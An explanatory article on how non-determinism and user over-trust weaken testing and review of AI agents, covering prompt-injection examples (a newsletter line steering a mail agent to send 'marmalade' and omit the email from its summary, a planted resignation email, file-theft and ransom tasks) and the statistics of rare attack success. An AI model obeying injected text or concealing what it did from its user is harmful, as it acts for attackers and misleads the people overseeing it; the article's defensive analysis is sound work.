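# Non-determinism and user over-trust as security risks in AI agents

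## The two risks and the checks they weaken

An AI agent is a language model that chooses a series of actions towards a user's goal and carries them out using tools. The model itself only produces text, but the tools turn some of that text into actions, such as sending an email, changing a file or moving money. This makes agents useful, but it also means that an outsider who gets the right text in front of an agent can sometimes steer what it does. Developers therefore test agents against such attacks before release, and they expect users to monitor what the agents do afterwards.

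Non-determinism and user over-trust weaken the checks on an AI agent. A non-deterministic agent can act differently when given the same task twice, so a successful test is only partial evidence of how it will act next time. People also sometimes rely too much on an agent that writes fluently and usually succeeds, and may then overlook the one time an attacker has manipulated it.

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), official guidance written jointly by five countries' cyber agencies, adds that agents work towards loosely specified objectives without continuous human intervention. The loop matters most for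 security.

### One run of a mail agent

For example, an agent with access to one person's mailbox might have three tools: one to list unread messages, one to open a message and one to send mail. The user asks it to summarise this morning's unread mail and answer anyone who asks whether Thursday's lunch is still on.

A layer of ordinary software, the harness, surrounds the model. In the sequence that Pirch and colleagues describe, the harness first assembles the model's input from standing instructions, tool descriptions, anything saved from earlier sessions, and the user's request. The model then produces structured text requesting the list of unread messages. The harness recognises this as a tool call, runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the input, and returns the full input to the model. Next, the model calls a tool to open the first message, the harness adds that message's text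 to the input, and the cycle repeats. One email is from a colleague asking about lunch, so the model calls the sending tool with a short reply. The loop stops when the model signals that it has finished or when the harness reaches its step limit. The user then receives a summary of the new emails and a note that the agent has replied to the colleague.

A run is one complete execution of an agent on one task. Its trajectory is the sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results in that run. The mail agent's trajectory is short, but *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports that agents that fix problems in software projects often need more than 40 steps. Users seldom see the whole trajectory, and how much they see depends on the settings and on the channel through which the agent replies.

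*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes the agent harness, which lets the model act, from the evaluation harness, which sets tasks and grades results. Here, "harness" covers both and means the ordinary software around the model that assembles its input, offers it tools and, in a test, records the outcome. The guide also makes a more important distinction between what an agent says and what it has done. A flight-booking agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. For the mail agent, the outcome is what the Sent folder contains.

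### A line in a newsletter

Suppose that one of the four unread emails is a garden centre's newsletter. A sentence below the tulip bulb offers is a request for any assistant reading the mailbox to reply with the single word "marmalade" and leave the newsletter out of the summary.

The harness adds this sentence to the same running input as everything else, and the model has to work out from wording and labels which sentences count as instructions. In one run the agent summarises the newsletter and perhaps mentions the strange request, while in another it sends "marmalade" to the garden centre and gives the user an ordinary summary of three emails. Sending the word does no harm in itself, but the sender has now learned that this mailbox has an agent that follows instructions from strangers.

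This is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material an agent reads so that the agent follows the attacker's instruction. A manipulated agent is one whose actions or statements an attacker has influenced through its inputs, memory or tools. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack on the agent in the company's web browser, in which a planted email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated it as authoritative and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI found the attack in its own testing, so no real resignation was sent.

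The weakness lies partly in how people build agents. Pirch and colleagues examined four popular open-source agents and found that all four fed trusted and untrusted text into one shared input. Operating systems keep programs out of each other's memory, but these agents have no equivalent separation between the user's request and instructions in untrusted text.

Researchers measure the danger by attack success rate, the percentage of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for prompt injection, scores each case as a success or failure based on whether the recorded trajectory shows that the attack worked. Email attacks had success rates between 2% and 20%.

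*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that produced a much larger set of attempts. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both 2025 models. Contestants could read the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Few real attackers know that much, so the researchers treat their results as an upper bound on vulnerability to one-shot attacks and make no claim about how often attacks succeed in practice. Contestants could also see the response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 times. The overall success rate is therefore about 13% of submissions, but about 3% of all attempts.

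### Testing before release, review during use

Nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection. OpenAI expects that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compares it to online scams. In the garden centre example, the agent is kept from emailing on injected instructions largely by two checks.

The developer makes the first check before release. Testers plant hostile emails in a mock inbox, run the agent and record a verdict for each case, such as "attack succeeded" or "attack failed". OpenAI has automated much of this. It trained a language model to write prompt injections, gave it a simulator that shows how the browser agent would react to a draft, and let it revise the draft several times before choosing a final attack. The company then trains the agent to resist the attacks that worked.

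The user makes the second check. OpenAI's browser agent asks for confirmation before consequential actions, such as sending an email or completing a purchase, and the company tells users to stop and verify that the action is right. These requests to allow or refuse an action are called approval prompts. Users can also catch problems afterwards by reading what the agent reports.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner government agencies recommend that organisations both attack their own agents in an isolated environment before deploying them and build in points of human control. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the agencies want a person to approve any action where an error would have serious consequences, such as deleting critical records. In a public notice in August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended that a person review, approve and monitor what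 agents do.

In theory, testing and user review should each catch attacks that the other misses. Testers can try hundreds of attacks before anyone's real mailbox is at risk. Users know things that no tester could, such as that they have no reason to write "marmalade" to a garden centre.

Testing only samples what an agent might do. A mail agent could encounter an endless variety of inboxes and respond to any one of them in several ways. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) points out that small differences early in a run compound, so the same agent can solve a task securely the first time and leave a security hole the second time. Benchmarks usually report a single run or an average, and neither shows how much results vary between runs. Huo and colleagues note that when a test fails, developers may be unable to tell whether the cause is a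 real defect, chance or something in the environment, because the same test can pass and fail with no change to the agent.

The user's check is weak for a different reason. Much of what the user reviews is the agent's own account, and if the attack worked, the manipulated agent wrote that account. In the marmalade run, the summary of three emails is accurate but incomplete, and nothing in it would prompt anyone to check the Sent folder. Dziemian and colleagues built their competition around this problem. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its closing message gave no sign of it. In one of their examples, a fake marketing email makes an agent mark a message about a critical deadline as read and omit it from the summary of urgent mail. The log of tool calls would reveal the attack, but the researchers consider such logs too long and complicated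 for people to inspect effectively. OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, has a separate category for attacks that exploit people's trust in agents.

An approval prompt would work better here because "Send 'marmalade' to the garden centre?" would look strange to the user. It helps only if the harness shows the prompt and the user reads it.

### What non-determinism is

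Non-determinism is variation in what an agent does when the task and the recorded settings are the same. The causes listed by the Australian Signals Directorate include chance in the model's output, differences in the surrounding text and changes in the environment. A log may capture none of these, so two entries can show the same task and configuration but different actions.

Non-determinism is distinct from error. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by measuring consistency. If an agent attempts one task many times and succeeds in a share p of the runs, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². The overall score is the average across tasks. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as an agent that always succeeds, so a high score doesn't show that an agent is accurate. At p = 0.9 the score is 0.64, and at p = 0.5 it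 is 0.

An average success rate doesn't show whether users can predict an agent's failures. Two mail agents might each handle 90% of requests correctly. If the first fails only on invoices in German, and on all of them, its users can learn to do those invoices themselves. Users of the second have no such pattern to learn if it fails at random on one in ten requests of every kind.

Unpredictability differs from non-determinism because it concerns what a person can foresee. A deterministic agent may still surprise its user, because nobody can guess how it will respond to a new sentence, even though it will always respond to that sentence in the same way. A non-deterministic agent can be predictable over many runs, just as a person can't foresee a single dice throw but can estimate how often each number will come up in a thousand throws.

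An agent can word its summaries differently every morning and still ignore every planted instruction, while a deterministic agent can be insecure on every run. *LivePI* describes a case close to the second. When the attacker posted the malicious instruction in a group chat, the attack succeeded uniformly on every model tested, so re-running the agent would not have made it safer. The researchers traced this partly to the harness, which labelled tool output as tool output but labelled messages from group members as if they came from the user.

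Rabanser and colleagues left attacks out of their study. The consistency formula can give a vulnerable agent a respectable score when it is applied to them. For example, if an injection works in 2% of runs, the agent's consistency is about 0.92.

Making agents deterministic would not make them secure. If the marmalade line worked on a deterministic agent, it would work every morning. But determinism would give testers and investigators better evidence. A tester who tried that exact newsletter would discover the problem on the first attempt, and an investigator could replay the run and watch it happen again, neither of which is guaranteed with a non-deterministic agent.

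### What over-trust is

Over-trust is relying on an agent more than its reliability in the situation warrants. Reliance itself is not a fault, because an agent saves no time if the user has to check its every action. A user can sensibly let the mail agent confirm lunch appointments unchecked after it has got them right for months, since that record covers the same kind of task and a mistake would require only an apology.

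The key phrase is "the situation at hand". As far as the user knows, the agent's months of good service all involved ordinary mail, so they are almost no evidence of how it will handle an email written to take control of it. A user who skims the summary on the day such an email arrives, because the summaries have always been fine, is relying on a record that does not apply, and that day looks the same to the user as any other.

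A closely related term is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), describes it as a tendency to over-trust a system that "has performed reliably in the past". The confidence an agent expresses can add to the problem. Rabanser and colleagues ask whether an agent that claims 80% confidence is right 80% of the time, and observe that when it isn't, users either over-trust the agent or hesitate unnecessarily.

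Outcomes are a poor guide to which users trusted an agent too much, because a user who had good reasons to rely on it can still be unlucky, and one who approves everything without checking may go years without harm.

### When both checks are imperfect

Non-determinism and over-trust can each exist without the other, so fixing one does not fix the other. An agent that sorts mail overnight with nobody reading its reports may behave very differently from run to run, but there is no user to over-trust it. A user may also blindly trust an agent that leaves the same important sender out of the summary every day.

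Non-determinism and user over-trust are more dangerous together. Suppose an attack works in one run out of fifty. A test of ten runs will probably miss it, and the developer will release the agent. The user then sees many runs without a problem and checks a little less closely each week. If testing and user review failed independently, the share of attempts that cause unnoticed harm would be the share that work multiplied by the share of those that the user misses. But the failures may not be independent, because the rarity that hides the attack from the tester also leads the user to stop checking.

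## Why the same agent acts differently from run to run

An attack can work in only one run out of fifty, even when the user's request and the planted email are the same each time. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the software that runs a language model normally chooses the model's words partly by chance. The rest comes from rounding differences in the model's arithmetic and from changes in the mailboxes, websites and servers around the agent.

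### Chance in the choice of words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. This is called sampling. The chosen token joins the input, and the model calculates new probabilities for the next position. An agent's tool calls are text too, so sampling can affect both how the agent words a summary and whether it sends an email.

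A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the most likely token more, and at zero the software always picks it.

Suppose the mail agent has just read the garden centre's newsletter, and its next token will determine what it does next. The probabilities at temperature 1 are invented, and those at other temperatures are calculated from them using the formula.

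| What the next token leads to | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.3 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the next email | 70% | 90.7% | 98.3% | 100% |
| Telling the user about the odd request | 20% | 7.4% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Sending "marmalade" | 10% | 1.9% | 0.15% | 0% |

The same attack on the same model works in one in ten runs at temperature 1, but in about one in 54 at 0.5 and one in 670 at 0.3. A tester who used a lower temperature than the released agent uses would therefore underestimate the danger.

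Lowering the temperature helps here only because the agent was already unlikely to send "marmalade". If a better-worded attack had raised the chance to 60%, with a single alternative at 40%, a temperature of 0.5 would increase that chance to 69%, and a temperature of zero would make the attack work every time.

Rabanser and colleagues note that users can't set the temperature of reasoning models, which generate intermediate working before they answer. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, notes that Anthropic's temperature scale runs from 0 to 1 and OpenAI's from 0 to 2, and that the same number may not produce the same sampling on both. Erdem also quotes Anthropic's warning in its documentation that results are not fully deterministic even at zero.

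### Rounding on a shared server

A language model can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature zero, where it always picks the likeliest token and so should produce the same text every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that a large Qwen model produced 80 different texts when given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

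The differences begin with floating point, the format computers usually use to store numbers. It keeps a limited number of significant digits, so the computer rounds after each addition, and the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a computer that kept only three significant digits would add 4 to 1,000 and round the result back to 1,000. Adding another 4 would again leave 1,000. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 8, and 1,000 plus 8 would round to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but order can still change the total. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

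Running a model involves an enormous number of such sums. When a model generates text, the software adds the numbers in a repeatable order, provided that the server is handling the same set of requests. Thinking Machines Lab argues that the common explanation for varying output, that a graphics processor splits the work among many cores which finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong. It repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result each time.

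A shared server, however, groups requests from many users into batches, and the size of these batches keeps changing. The software divides up the sums in whichever way keeps the cores busy. Each core can handle a whole sum for one request when the batch is large, but when it is small, the software may split a single sum between several cores and combine the parts, which changes the order of addition. The mail agent's request might share a batch with three others at 9:00 and with thirty at 9:05, and its probabilities could then differ in their last digits. This difference comes only from the size of the batch, as other users' text doesn't leak into the agent's input.

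A change in the last digits usually has no effect, but it can reverse the ranking of two tokens that are almost tied. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the text may differ too. In the Feynman test, eight runs in 1,000 took the rarer branch at the first split. Both branches were true, so the test shows that wording can vary at temperature zero but doesn't measure how often an agent's actions would. An agent would act differently only if the nearly tied tokens led to different tool calls.

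Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the three operations that involve long sums so that each request's numbers are always added in the same order, whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 texts were identical, but the software ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the ordinary software and 55 seconds on the first deterministic version. Improving one of the three operations cut this to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than the ordinary software took. The company attributes much of the slowdown to unoptimised code. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), SGLang, a widely available program for running language models, has since built on this work.

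### Changes around the agent

Even if its arithmetic were repeatable, the mail agent would seldom receive the same input twice. New mail arrives, and the date in its standing instructions changes. A note saved from yesterday's session may add a paragraph to today's input, or a colleague's agent may already have answered the question about lunch. Inputs are even less stable for agents that search the web, because pages and search rankings change. The order in which the harness lists the tools can also vary, which matters most in scoring tests.

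Variation in tool results counts as non-determinism only if the harness doesn't record it. An investigator who has the full text of each result can see that two runs had different inputs.

An agent's environment also affects whether it encounters an attack. Suppose the listing tool returns only the ten newest messages and the garden centre's newsletter is tenth. If one more email arrives, the newsletter drops off the list and the agent never reads the line about marmalade. A tester who saw only the final result might conclude that the agent had resisted the attack, when it had never encountered it.

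Timing had a large effect in Erdem's study, which ran agents based on four models 100 times each against the same practice target. While Erdem was testing Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's overloaded servers rejected 91 of the agent's 1,135 requests, which cut short 39 of the 100 runs. The agent achieved one of its three objectives in 84% of the first 50 runs but only 54% of the last 50, with the same prompt and target.

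The harness had logged these rejected requests as refusals, so an early draft of the study reported that Claude refused to continue in 42% of runs. Erdem then checked the full logs and found that every supposed refusal was an error from an overloaded server. Without those logs, readers would have concluded that the model was unpredictable.

Model updates are harder to notice because a company can change the model behind a service without telling its users. Erdem warns that this may make it impossible to repeat the study exactly. Repeating a test many times in one afternoon doesn't show the effect of updates, because every run uses the same version of the model. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests at regular intervals for this reason.

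### Small differences over many steps

A long run gives these small differences many chances to matter. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of repeating what it did last time at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance that it repeats a whole 20-step run is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Over 40 steps, a length that the software-repair agents described by Huo and colleagues often exceed, the chance falls to about 13%. To have a 90% chance of repeating all 20 steps, the agent would need to repeat each one about 99.5% of the time.

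The steps are not fully independent, because one cause can affect many of them. An overloaded server or an outdated note in memory may disrupt most of one run and leave the next untouched. When differences cluster this way, more runs repeat in full than the calculation suggests. Some steps are also more likely to vary than others. The mail agent will almost always begin by listing the unread messages, but it may respond to the newsletter in different ways. Once two runs diverge, their later steps are hard to compare because the model is working from different text.

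In Erdem's data, when the agent used GPT-4o-mini, its commands began to vary widely between runs at about the fourth step. Claude's successful runs followed almost the same path for nine steps and diverged sharply at the thirteenth.

Different trajectories can lead to the same result. The mail agent can open four emails in any order and still send the same reply about lunch. The 36% figure measures exact repetition, which matters more to someone reconstructing an incident than to a user who only wants a reply sent. In an attack, a single changed step can be trivial if it alters a greeting, or serious if it is the step that sends mail.

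### How much agents vary in practice

In one of the broadest attempts to measure this variation, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks. The first was a subset of 165 questions from GAIA, which require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. The second was τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They used 26 of its airline tasks after excluding 24 with known errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero except for the reasoning models, which kept their default settings.

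The study uses twelve metrics of reliability. Four measure consistency: whether repeated runs agree on success or failure, whether they contain the same mix of actions, whether those actions come in the same order, and whether the runs use similar amounts of time and money. The other eight measure how well the agent copes with faults and changes, how accurately it judges its own chances of success, and how often and how badly it breaks rules.

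The formula for outcome consistency, (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, comes from the variance of a result that can only be success or failure. That variance is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds nine times in ten and one that fails nine times in ten both score 0.64, because 2p − 1 is 0.8 for the first and −0.8 for the second, and both have the same square.

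This symmetry is reasonable for a measure of consistency but would be misleading for a measure of security, because an injection that works in 10% of runs would get the same score as one that works in 90%. The study covers only ordinary work.

Five runs are also a small sample for this formula. An agent that succeeds at random half the time has a true score of 0, but its measured score over five runs would average 0.2, because some sets of five would contain mostly successes or mostly failures by chance. The published scores for inconsistent agents are therefore probably a little too high.

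Even so, the researchers found low outcome consistency in every model, and agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. Sampling can't have caused this in the models run at temperature zero, but it may have contributed in the reasoning models. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. They were generally more consistent on τ-bench, where they had a fixed set of tools, than on GAIA, where many tasks required them to use the open web.

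Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to approach a task. Some models were also more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions than on its easier ones, probably because they failed the hard ones every time. Across 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. Two benchmarks, each with a single harness, are a narrow basis for claims about agents in general, but the pattern held across all three companies.

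Erdem's study covers far fewer situations but repeats one of them many more times. The agents, all based on models from 2024 and 2025, simulated a break-in on a server deliberately set up with three vulnerable services. A run counted as a full success if the agent got into all three. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in 85 of its 100 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56, and qwen2.5-coder:14b, a smaller model that ran on the researcher's own computer, in 25.

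Applying Rabanser and colleagues' formula to these results gives Gemini a score of 0.49, the Qwen model 0.25 and GPT-4o-mini 0.01. The Qwen model scores as more consistent than GPT-4o-mini because it failed more regularly.

Erdem also compared the order in which the agents moved through the stages of the break-in. Gemini followed 48 distinct sequences in its 100 runs, the Qwen model 69 and GPT-4o-mini 98. No two of GPT-4o-mini's 56 successful runs followed the same sequence. All three models ran at a temperature of 0.3, so sampling probably accounts for some of the variety. Claude can't be compared with them because the harness left its temperature at the default of 1.0 and the overloaded servers cut many of its runs short.

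The harness also influenced the routes. It prompted agents to move on when they repeated themselves or stayed too long in one stage, and it stopped them after 25 steps. The study used only one target, so it can't show how much the same agents would vary on other work. It does show that a single run would have been a poor guide to any of the agents. For example, a run of GPT-4o-mini was nearly as likely to end in some degree of failure as in complete success.

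### What deterministic inference would fix

Inference means running a trained model to produce output. One proposal is to make it deterministic by fixing the order of the arithmetic and setting the temperature to zero. Developers could also keep a higher temperature and save the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws. Either way, exactly the same input would always produce the same output.

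A deterministic agent would make it easier for a developer to reproduce a failure and test a repair. Suppose the mail agent had sent "marmalade" and the operator had kept the complete input. The developer could delete the planted sentence, or label the email more clearly as untrusted, and see whether the agent still sent the word. With a non-deterministic agent, any improvement might be luck. The harness would also have to supply the same tool results as before, which is the purpose of replaying recorded runs.

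The guarantee holds only under narrow conditions. Thinking Machines Lab notes that the same calculation may give different results on different hardware or software versions. Only the server's operator can install the fix, so a business that rents access to a model depends on the provider to offer it. Rabanser and colleagues observe that some agents may need a temperature above zero to reach their best accuracy.

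A more serious limitation is that real inputs seldom repeat exactly, and a slight change can alter what an agent does. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model reword each task in five ways, adding the typos and abbreviations of everyday messages while keeping the meaning. Some models did almost as well as with the original wording, but others did noticeably worse, especially on GAIA. The researchers suggest that an agent that interprets a question slightly differently may start with a different web search, and that its path may then diverge further with each step.

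Most of the models coped much better with random tool failures and changes to the format of tool results than with small changes to a task's wording. With deterministic inference, a given wording would always get the same response, but another wording with the same meaning could still get a different one.

This matters for security because attackers choose their own wording. If a deterministic agent ignores the marmalade sentence once, repeating the same test a thousand times adds no information. The sentence might still work in German, or if it were placed above the tulip bulbs instead of below them. An attacker with access to the same agent could try different versions in private until one worked. That version might still fail against the victim, whose mailbox would contain different emails, but it would be more likely to work than an untested one.

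Testers can vary the emails instead of repeating them, so that each run covers a new situation. This works best if the released agent is deterministic too. If it runs on ordinary shared servers, a test with fixed arithmetic would miss some of the variation its users will encounter.

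## What test runs can show about rare failures

If the marmalade line works on the mail agent in one run out of fifty, a test of ten runs will show no failures about 82% of the time (0.98^10). A security test estimates a probability, and like an opinion poll, it has a margin of error that depends heavily on sample size.

### The margin of error on a clean test

Suppose an attack works with probability p in each run, and no run affects the next. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. A tester can find the value of p at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time, and treat anything higher as implausible. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

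p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small p, the bound is about 3/n. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so np is about 3.

| Clean runs | Exact bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be about 1%. A developer who wants to lower that upper bound to 0.1% needs about 3,000 clean runs. One failure in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%.

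The 95% describes the method, which sets the bound too low at most one time in twenty. The chance that this particular agent's failure rate is below its bound may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios against a browser agent using Claude Opus 5, a 2026 Anthropic model. If each scenario counts as one observation, the upper bound on the true success rate is 2.3% at 95% confidence. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 129 scenarios are too few to rule out an attack that works one time in fifty.

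This kind of testing is impractical when failures are very rare. Rabanser and colleagues, who borrow their idea of reliability from older safety-critical industries, cite an American aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Without other evidence, it would take about three billion flight hours with no catastrophic error to support a claim that the target had been met.

### Comparing two versions

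A developer who has retrained an agent will want to know whether the new version is safer, which can take far more runs than putting a bound on either version. The usual formula for the number of runs per version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, which means that if the versions were equally safe, the test would wrongly show a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is the probability of detecting the difference if it is real. The term in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the rates, small differences take many runs to detect.

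For failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.014875 / 0.000025, or roughly 4,700 runs per version. The tester would then expect about 47 failures from the old version and 23 or 24 from the new one. With 300 runs each, the expected numbers would be 3 and 1.5, and in nearly a third of such tests the old version would have no more failures than the new one. Halving a higher rate takes far fewer runs to confirm, about 430 per version for a drop from 10% to 5%.

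### An attacker who tries again

The garden centre can send a newsletter every week, and it needs only one to work. An attack that succeeds with probability p fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. That chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt and 95% at the 299th.

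About 300 clean runs rule out a 1% failure rate because an attack with that rate would very probably have worked by then. So if a developer tests an attack n times and it never works, the failure rate could still be high enough to give an attacker with n attempts a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts by email cost almost nothing, although each failed one gives the user a chance to notice the odd request.

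The attacker can also send one newsletter to many mailboxes. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates how many failures a released model will produce by multiplying the measured failure rate by the expected number of requests. At a rate of 0.1%, a million hostile emails would lead to about 1,000 successful attacks. This total is the same whether the failures are spread evenly or fall on a few mailboxes, but it depends on what counts as a failure, so the study repeats the calculation with three definitions. The strictest counts only harmful answers, the next adds answers to requests the model should have refused, and the broadest adds gibberish. Any errors in classifying the answers would also affect the total.

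### Two agents with the same average

An agent may be vulnerable only to certain attacks, like the agent that failed only on German invoices, and an average failure rate won't reveal this. Suppose a tester runs two mail agents on a large collection of planted emails, and each fails 1% of the time overall. Agent A has a 1% chance of failing on any given email. Agent B always fails on 1% of the emails and never fails on the others.

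An attacker who picks one email at random and sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once against Agent A. The chance against Agent B stays at 1%, because an email that fails once will always fail. But an attacker who sends 100 different emails has a 63% chance against either agent, so Agent B is safer only against attackers who don't change their wording.

The distinction affects how testers should divide their runs between new emails and repeats. If they run 300 different emails once each, they learn the same amount about the average failure rate for both agents. If they run ten emails 30 times each, they have a 95% chance of seeing Agent A fail at least once, but about a 90% chance of seeing no failures from Agent B. With Agent B they have only ten observations, so the upper bound on the failure rate for new emails is 26%, not 1%.

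Real agents fall between these extremes. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) gives each prompt its own probability of a safe answer, then averages the chance of at least one unsafe answer across prompts. Averaging after applying the retry formula can never give a higher result than putting the average probability into the formula. If some prompts almost always get a safe answer, attack success rises slowly at high numbers of attempts, because the prompts that remain are the hardest to break.

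Pass@k is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts, while pass^k, which Rabanser and colleagues mention as an existing measure of consistency, is the chance that it succeeds in all k. An agent that does a task correctly 90% of the time has a pass@10 of almost 100% and a pass^10 of about 35%. Pass@10 matters to a programmer who can ask for ten drafts and keep the best one, while pass^10 matters to someone who relies on the mail agent for ten mornings in a row.

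A defence has to block every attempt, because an attacker needs only one to succeed. A defence that blocks 99% of attempts has only a 37% chance of blocking 100 in a row.

### Attack results by number of attempts

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an early government measurement of this effect in its *Technical Blog* in January 2025. It tested agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, using AgentDojo, a public test framework that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack chat and a bank. In each test, the agent encountered a prompt injection while working on an ordinary request.

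CAISI chose five tasks for the injections. The mildest was emailing a stranger a harmless message, and the most severe was stealing the user's largest files, deleting the originals and sending a ransom note. The average success rate was 57% on one attempt and 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times. If every case had carried the same 57% risk, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always have succeeded, so some cases must have been much harder to break than others.

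The average also hid differences in consequences. The attack that made the agent download and run a malicious script often succeeded, and it could have enabled many other kinds of attack. Data theft succeeded less often, but CAISI warns against ignoring it for that reason. Developers can learn more from the rate for each task than from the average. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case and the frequency of security-critical failures alongside the mean.

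By 2026, some developers were publishing attack success rates by number of attempts in their system cards, which describe how they tested a model. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported figures from the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. When the agent operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Additional safeguards reduced the rate after 200 attempts to 57.1%. So the same model could look immune or highly vulnerable depending on where it worked and how often the attacker could try.

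The security firm Gray Swan has run such tests on models from several companies. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. In a later Gray Swan test, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The lowest rate for a model from outside Anthropic was 16.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark.

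The last column below applies the retry formula to the one-attempt rate, as if every case carried the same risk.

| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Reported success | If all cases were equally risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five hijacking tasks | 57% | 25 | 80% | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
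| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, later Gray Swan test | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Opus 5, later Gray Swan test | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, later Gray Swan test | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |

The reported figure is lower in every row, as would be expected if risk varied between cases. Opus 4.5 resembles Agent A over ten attempts but not over 100. By then, attempts have succeeded in the easier cases but failed in more than a third of cases. A one-attempt score can't show this. Allowing 15 attempts multiplied the success rate by about ten for Opus 5 and by six to seven for Sol.

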